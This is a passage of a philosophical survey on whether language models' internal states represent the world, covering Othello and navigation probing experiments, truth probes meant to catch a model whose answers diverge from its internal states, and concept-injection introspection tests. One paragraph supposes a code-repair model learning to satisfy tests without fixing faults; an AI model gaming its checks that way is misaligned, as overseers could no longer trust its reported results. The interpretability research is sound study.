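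Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the point of the procedure is accuracy, since that is what the raters are trying to judge. This reply depends on people's intentions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that because they describe a model's states as non-basic representations, whose content depends partly on other systems that already have content.

### Training on text alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that, in some domains, learning to predict text can be enough to give a model states that are about the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so it is more efficient for a model to track the situation than to memorize the descriptions. For example, a model that stored how often each pair of 1,000 towns is mentioned together would need 499,500 counts, while a map of the towns would need only 2,000 numbers, two coordinates for each town.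 If the map predicts the counts nearly as well as storing them would, training tends to favor states that work like a map.

They consider this most plausible for formal domains such as the board game Othello, where a network that learned to predict moves came to track the position on the board. Even there, the rules and the list of moves together determine the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated property of the text.

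They also suggest that examples in a prompt can set a task that concerns the world. In one experiment, researchers gave the model GPT-3 several color names with the numerical codes that screens use for them, and it then produced good codes for related colors. A model might adjust its activations to such a task without changing its weights. Success still meant matching codes that people had assigned, but those codes correspond closely to measurable properties of light.

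The main objection is that training a model to predict text gives its states only the function of tracking text. Suppose a guidebook misprint puts Cedar 20 km from Ash instead of 50 km, and most later writers copy it. Training then makes "20" more likely, because that is the token that came next in most of the texts. A model that had worked out the true distance from other evidence would have a higher prediction error if it gave that distance. Repeating the misprint reduces the model's error, whereas a toad that snaps at cardboard gets no food.

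Training on text is awkward for anyone who solves the distality problem in Millikan's way, by asking what nourished the frog's ancestors. Flies nourished them, so the frog's state is about the fly rather than the light reaching its eye. In training on text, the counterpart of nourishment is a correct prediction, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the trained system's states are about the text rather than the town it describes.

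A defender can answer that the map-like numbers predicted thousands of different sentences because the towns lie along the road in that order and people write more about places near them. On Shea's theory, a state's content comes from the relation that explains the system's success, and the road seems to be part of that explanation. The objector will say that the writers' habits explain the success more directly, and that the road only explains the habits. The training history fits both descriptions as long as the text agrees with the facts, but where they disagree, training rewards agreement with the text.

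Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a theory of content should serve scientific explanation, so they regard traditional worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided. That may be reasonable when the choice is between "fly" and "frog food", but it is harder to accept when the choice is between a town and a word, because they claim that models represent things outside language.

Wu takes the more skeptical view that training produces states that encode the statistics of text. Wu cites research from 2024 in which models responded to surface wording and word order when logical structure should have mattered. Such failures fit this view but do not establish it, because people's reasoning also varies with a problem's wording, and we do not conclude that their thoughts are about words.

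Coelho Mollo and Millière's view also has an odd consequence. They imagine two models with the same weights. One was trained to predict text and then tuned on preferences, while the other only learned to predict text and reached those weights by coincidence. The two would give the same answers to every question, but the states that got their content from preference tuning in the first model would lack that content in the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence, which is a milder form of the Swampman problem.

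### Meaning as relations among states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that critics of language models overrate reference, and that a concept's conceptual role, meaning its relations to other concepts, matters more. People understand the phrase "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. They would also recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one the size of a house, without ever having considered either. Either would count as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

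On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell what it means, and knowing that it trained on text is not enough. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains clues to conceptual roles because people's concepts produced it, just as the Moon's movements contain clues to gravity. They also report that researchers have matched word vectors from two languages well enough to translate between them, without starting from a list of matching words. The words must therefore stand in similar relations in both languages.

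This approach accounts for the concepts "unicorn" and "and" more easily than a causal theory does, but relations alone leave too many interpretations open. One of Piantadosi and Hill's examples is the equation f = m × a, which relates force to mass and acceleration exactly as V = I × R relates voltage to current and resistance. A system with three states related in this way could represent either set of quantities.

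Defenders can add more relations, for instance between force and pushing, until only one interpretation fits. In a person, some of these relations lead to states caused by pushes, but in a model trained only on text they lead to more states trained on text, so they don't settle whether a state is about Ash or the word "Ash". Putnam's Twin Earth raises a similar difficulty, since "water" has the same relations to other concepts there as it does on Earth.

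Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. Their view gives a good reason to think that a model's states could support reasoning about stamps even if the model has never encountered a stamp. But it does not explain what would make T about a particular town.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. They argue that the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in recognizable reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They conclude that there is strong evidence that activations refer to things and can be true or false.

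However, most of these conditions do not determine whether a state represents the town or the text. T carries information about both, and the three numbers for the towns share a structure with both. A state's effect on the model's output shows that the model uses the state, but not what the state represents. Only selection has much chance of separating the two, and what training selects for is itself in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what models represent in the world.

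### Images, tools and tasks that can fail

Many models in 2025 and 2026 take in images, operate software and are trained on whether they complete tasks. Images add a link to Ash that does not pass through anyone's beliefs, since a camera can record a road sign that contradicts the guidebook. But they also add a nearer link, the pattern of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images are enough. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions. Success depended only on the match, so it is unclear whether CLIP's states had the function of tracking anything beyond it.

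Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is not enough either. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model divided a spoken request into steps a robot could carry out. The developers did not use the robot's successes and failures to train the language model, so its states kept whatever content they had before. In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines perception, movement and success. Some states in these newer systems persist because they help the robot bring about a certain result in the world.

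The misprint shows how the kind of training can matter. Suppose one model plans routes for an electric van and is rewarded in training only if the van arrives. A plan that relied on the guidebook would leave the van without power after 20 km.

| Kind of training | Distance from Ash to Cedar that it favors | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 20 km | What writers wrote |
| Ratings by people who trust the guidebook | 20 km | What the raters believe |
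| Ratings by people who measure the road | 50 km | The raters' measurements |
| Deliveries by van | 50 km | Whether the van arrives |

The van example gives a teleological theorist the best reason to say that a state of the model represents the road. The model may get all its information about the road as text, including battery readings and messages from the driver, just as toads get all their visual information about worms as light. On a theory like Millikan's, the state can still represent the road, because tracking the text would have brought success only if the text matched the road.

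Training on tasks still leaves some causes that are nearer to the model than the events themselves. The algorithm receives only a record of the van's arrival, and a faulty sensor at the depot could produce the same record. Similarly, developers may reward a model that repairs software if its program passes a set of tests. If a program can pass the tests without fixing the fault, the model's states may come to track what the tests check. This problem is less serious than the misprint, because a working sensor responds to the van whatever anyone believes about the distance, but the content still depends on how closely the reward follows the result.

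The effect may also be limited to some of a model's states. Landau and Keren draw on Shea to argue that interaction, feedback and stable patterns of success can give a system's states content. A model that has repaired thousands of programs has this kind of history with files and error messages, but probably not with Napoleon or uranium. If predicting text gives a state only the function of tracking text, some of the model's states could be about files and others about words.

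Tool use also makes it harder to say which part of a system has the content. Suppose the route planner writes "Ash to Cedar: 50 km" in a file and reads it a week later. The candidates include the activations, the file, and the whole cycle of writing, reading and acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that some of this content matches no human concept. The numbers a model stores for Ash and Cedar might reflect the road, the football rivalry and much else that makes people mention the two towns together, and so might represent a kind of closeness for which we have no word. They still require a theory of such contents to distinguish them from mere correlation, explain how they can be wrong and help predict what happens when someone changes the states.

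## Experiments on what a network's internal states track and do

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, change some of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a living brain. This makes it possible to turn parts of a causal theory into experiments. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb:

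1. The pattern carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform a task.
3. It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding took these criteria from conditions that many philosophers accept and did not present them as a complete theory. Her contribution was to describe an experiment for each criterion.

### Testing for information with a probe

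A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from a network's activations alone. A researcher might record the activations for thousands of words, label each word as a noun or a verb, train the probe on some of the words and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the new words, the activations carry information about the property.

Subtracting the probe's average loss on new words from the initial uncertainty about the property, both in bits, gives a minimum for how much information the activations carry about it. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one a word is. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A better probe might have a lower loss, so the activations may carry more, and a probe that fails does not show that the information is missing.

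This test has the weaknesses of any theory based on covariation. The activations also carry information about everything that correlates with being a noun, such as following "the". A powerful probe may also compute something that the network does not. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could recover a list of chess-like moves from a network's activations, learn the rules of the game during its own training and use them to work out the board. One safeguard is to train the probe on random labels. A probe that can learn those must be memorizing, so its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

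### Testing for use with an intervention

A researcher can test whether the network uses the information by removing it and seeing whether the output gets worse. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", for which a language model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If the model prefers "waves" because its activations represent "man" as singular, removing the information about grammatical number should make the two verbs about equally likely.

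But the same change might also destroy information about the sentence's structure, which could be why the output got worse. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions after the change. Researchers can check only a limited number of other properties, and some are hard to separate. Harding accepts that if two properties went together in training and nobody can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent, which is an experimental version of the disjunction problem.

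### Why misrepresentation is the hardest to test

Harding's test for misrepresentation reverses the previous one. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaving everything else as it was. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation misrepresented the word.

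One difficulty is finding the right change to make. The researcher could copy an activation from a similar sentence, but this assumes that the model represents the word correctly there. A more basic difficulty is that "better output" depends on the task. Suppose a model has learned from text that copies the guidebook misprint, and one of its activations leads it to write that Cedar is 20 km from Ash, when the true distance is 50 km. A researcher changes the activation so that the model writes "50". This improves the output if the task is to state the true distance, so by Harding's test the activation misrepresented the distance. But if the task is to predict what writers say, the change makes the output worse, and the test does not count the activation as a misrepresentation. The experiment has the same result in both cases, so we cannot interpret it without already knowing what the state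 is for.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third criterion. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state has a role in the mechanism behind this behavior. He objects that errors in a representation do not always explain failure. For example, a driver who uses only highways can rely on a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about every other street.

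The map shows that success is a poor guide to accuracy. But it is wrong about the other streets, so it can misrepresent and is not a counterexample to the criterion that representations must be able to misrepresent. If we drop that criterion, we can say that a state carries useful information, but we lose the feature that separated thoughts from smoke and tree rings.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

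The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but the current color of each disc has to be worked out from the order of play.

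In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in games of Othello from the earlier moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction in new games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

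To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another network only on games that did not begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. In tests that included games with that opening, it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Yetman concludes that the network cannot be looking up stored sequences. This seems right, although some of the test positions may have come up in training, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

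Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The low error rate therefore depended on the network's training and not just on the probe's extra layer.

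In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. These probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if the player is white. The disc is black whenever m × t = 1. If a weighted sum a × m + b × t + c were positive for black discs and negative for white ones, then:

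- adding the two cases with black discs (m = t = 1 and m = t = −1) would give 2c > 0;
- adding the two cases with white discs (m = 1, t = −1 and m = −1, t = 1) would give 2c < 0.

Both cannot be true, so no linear probe can read the color from m and t, even though together they determine it.

This result is a reason for caution when inferring what a network represents from a successful probe. Someone who had only the first probes would probably have concluded that the network represents black and white discs. "Mine" and "yours" better match what a simple later layer could read, but the information about color is also present.

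### Editing the board

Both groups also picked a position and a square and edited the activations until the probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted an error for each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in many small steps, while Nanda and colleagues added the direction that their probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

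| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's color, in positions that can occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Changing a disc's color, in positions that cannot occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc's color by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

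Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 errors amounts to about one wrong move in every 17 positions. This is strong evidence that the network uses the states the probes found. The result is most impressive for the impossible positions, because the network had no chance to learn which moves are legal in them.

The network seems to use other methods alongside its internal board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares become readable. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still changed the network's moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the board still affects its choices at that stage.

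These edits make the network act on a false board, but they don't directly apply Harding's test for misrepresentation, which starts with an error the network made itself. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, and it chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time, so one could run the test on that network. If probes showed a wrong board before some of these moves, and correcting it produced a legal move, the network would have misrepresented the position. The task is clear here because the rules determine which moves are legal.

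It is less clear that any of this concerns a world outside the text, since the rules and the moves together determine the position. The main experiment also involved no discs or players. A program generated the 20 million games, so the nearest thing to a board in the network's causal history was whatever record the program kept of the position. The network trained on games between people had a causal link to real play, but its best probes were wrong 9.4% of the time. The board was probably harder to recover in this case because there were far fewer games to learn from and players' strategies affected the moves.

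Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven types of language model, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and had very similar board features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but the similarity does not show whether the features are about a board or about a property of move lists.

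### Routes without a map, and orbits without gravity

Later experiments suggest that a network can have accurate states about parts of a situation without a coherent model of the whole. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why correct next moves are weak evidence of such a model. In their example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal as long as the column is not full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

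They proposed two better tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position. The second checks whether, when two sequences lead to different positions, the network allows some continuation after one but not the other, even if the difference appears only many moves later.

They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The networks almost always chose a possible turn, usually found the shortest route, and had activations that seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' routes implied, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The networks also performed badly on detours.

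This shows that a probe's success at finding location is no evidence that the network has a map. The states that seemed to encode location may still have been about location, just as a visitor may know which corner they are on without knowing how the streets connect.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how networks adapt to new tasks. The researchers trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had organized its knowledge around Newton's laws, but its force predictions were poor and implied a meaningless law of gravity, which changed with the set of solar systems they used.

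In the same study, networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if both boards allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the editing experiments, which measured only whether the legal moves changed. A network could use information about individual discs to find the legal moves and still not rely on the whole board when it learns something new.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity did not emerge, which its introduction describes as still unclear. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them by a force, and Kepler was certainly thinking about planets. Similarly, a network with no state for gravitational force may still have states for where the planets are. These results therefore do more to limit which contents we can attribute to a network than to show that it has none.

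### A definition that separates the world from the data

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that keeps the world apart from the data the network receives. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera. The living room is the world W, the camera turns it into images X, and the network turns the images into activations Z and then into signals to the motors. Let M be a floor plan that shows the robot's position. The activations contain M as a world model if:

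φ(W) = g(Z)

where φ is a simple way of getting from the room to the floor plan, and g is a simple way of getting from the activations to the floor plan, such as a linear probe. The floor plan that a person would draw by looking at the room must match the one that the probe reads from the network.

The definition adds three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is learned only if an equally simple probe could not read it directly from the data.
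- It is emergent only if it is not already easy to read from the output.
- It is causal only if it helps determine some aspect of what the network does.

The first condition matters for maps of places because word counts can already contain a rough map. Finding such a map in a language model therefore does not show that the model did more than preserve it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make this point about the representations of places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2.

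A 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of product reviews provides an example of the causal condition. One of its units tracked whether the review was favorable. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the unit's activation at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1.

Separating W from X also clarifies the misprint. If M is the true distance between the towns, the equation fails, because that distance is 50 km and the probe reads 20 km. If M is the distance most writers believe to be correct, the equation holds. The writers are part of the world too, so by the definition, the network then has a world model of their beliefs. In the reviews example, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves take the model to be of the writer's feelings, not the product.

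The definition therefore does not solve the disjunction problem. In its strict form, it favors whichever M always matches, so the network can never be wrong. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow the match to be approximate, as it must be for real networks, but then something else has to explain why a mismatch is the network's mistake and not a sign that we chose the wrong M.

### Probes for truth

A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true would be useful because it might reveal when the model's answers differ from what its internal states indicate. Researchers have trained probes for this purpose on a model's activations as it processes true and false statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two such methods and found that the probes generalized badly. A probe that did well on simple statements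 could fail when the statements contained "not", which suggests that it had learned something that was only correlated with truth in its training examples.

One of the methods used no labels. It looked for a feature that behaves as truth should, in that a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that other properties, such as being commonly believed, can behave the same way.

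It is hard to tell whether a probe tracks truth or common opinion. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 statements, and common opinion is right about 950 of them. A probe that tracks common opinion perfectly will be 95% accurate as a probe for truth. Only the other 50 statements can reveal the difference, and if the researcher shares the common opinion about those, the probe will seem perfect.

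Accuracy is also not enough to make a state a belief. Yetman reports that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for a model's states to count as beliefs: they should be accurate, cohere with one another, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model writes. Yetman thinks the last condition should include more detail about the mechanism. None of the four outright excludes a state that follows common opinion, but such a state would be less accurate on subjects where people are often wrong.

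### Active concepts and beliefs

Even a perfect probe for "Paris" would show only that something to do with Paris was active. The model might be treating "Paris is the capital of France" as true, considering whether it is true, or writing a story in which it is false. David Chalmers addresses this difference in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that researchers should try to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as what it believes, what it wants and how probable it takes something to be. A central challenge, which he calls thought logging, is to build a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

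Causal theories of content give only part of what such a log needs. They might explain why one state is about dogs, another about cats and a third about chasing. The log would also have to show which animal is chasing the other, a problem Ogden and Richards left to future psychology, and whether the system believes this or merely considers it. The difference between believing and considering probably depends on how the states affect reasoning and action.

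The Othello network is an unusually easy case. A probe attaches each value to a particular square, so the value reads something like "there is an opponent's disc on E6", which can be true or false. The network also uses this information only to choose a move. A language model can mention a claim to reject it, so its states are much harder to sort into beliefs and other attitudes.

### When researchers inject a state

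Editing a network's activations, like stimulating a brain with an electrode, produces a state without its usual cause. In the Othello experiments, researchers produced the state for a black disc on a square where no move had put one. The network's next move was legal on the board that the edited states represented, but could be illegal on the board that the real moves had produced. The best explanation is that the edited state kept its usual content and was false. If a state meant whatever caused it, this one would instead mean something like "edited by a researcher", and it would be correct.

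Theories that rely on functions can easily explain a state produced by editing the network, because an unusual cause does not change what a state is for. Dretske's and Fodor's theories treat the edit like an electrode in a brain, so Dretske can exclude it as a disturbance, but Fodor's conditions fail.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether language models can report on their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produced and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials with the most favorable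 settings. In some cases it did so before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason for it. The injected state therefore affected the model's account of what it had been doing, which is evidence that the model used that state.

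Lindsey could call the injected state "bread" only because text about bread normally produces it, so the experiment starts from the kind of causal link that these theories describe. The model's answer of "bread" confirms that the state leads to the right word, but it doesn't show whether the state is about bread or about the word "bread".

It is also unclear whether the injected "bread" state is mistaken. If an electrode makes a person think of a dog, the person has made no error unless they also come to believe that a dog is there. The edited Othello state was false because the network uses such states as a record of the game. The "bread" state need not be false, because one can think of bread without believing that there is any. If the model then reports a thought about bread, its report may be true. Whether an injected state is an error thus depends on both its content and the attitude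 toward that content, which Chalmers wants to record.

### Where experiments on the finished network stop

Probes and interventions give the same results on two networks with the same weights, even if one got its weights by training and the other by chance. These experiments therefore cannot show whether the two networks differ in what their states are about, as teleological theories imply.

Experiments on the trained network are still relevant to a theory of function. Landau and Keren argue that a state's content depends partly on the parts of the system that use it, so researchers need to trace how one component affects another. If later layers do not use a state, for example, it is hard to argue that training kept it because of the information it carries.

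Researchers can also vary a model's training history, as Li and colleagues did when they left out a quarter of the possible Othello games. Researchers could train one model on guidebooks with the misprint and another on corrected ones, or reward one for predicting text and another for getting a van to its destination. Comparing the models in each pair would show which facts each kind of training leads a model's states to follow. But if the state in the model trained on the misprint follows the misprint, the comparison will not show whether that state correctly tracks what people write or misrepresents the road.
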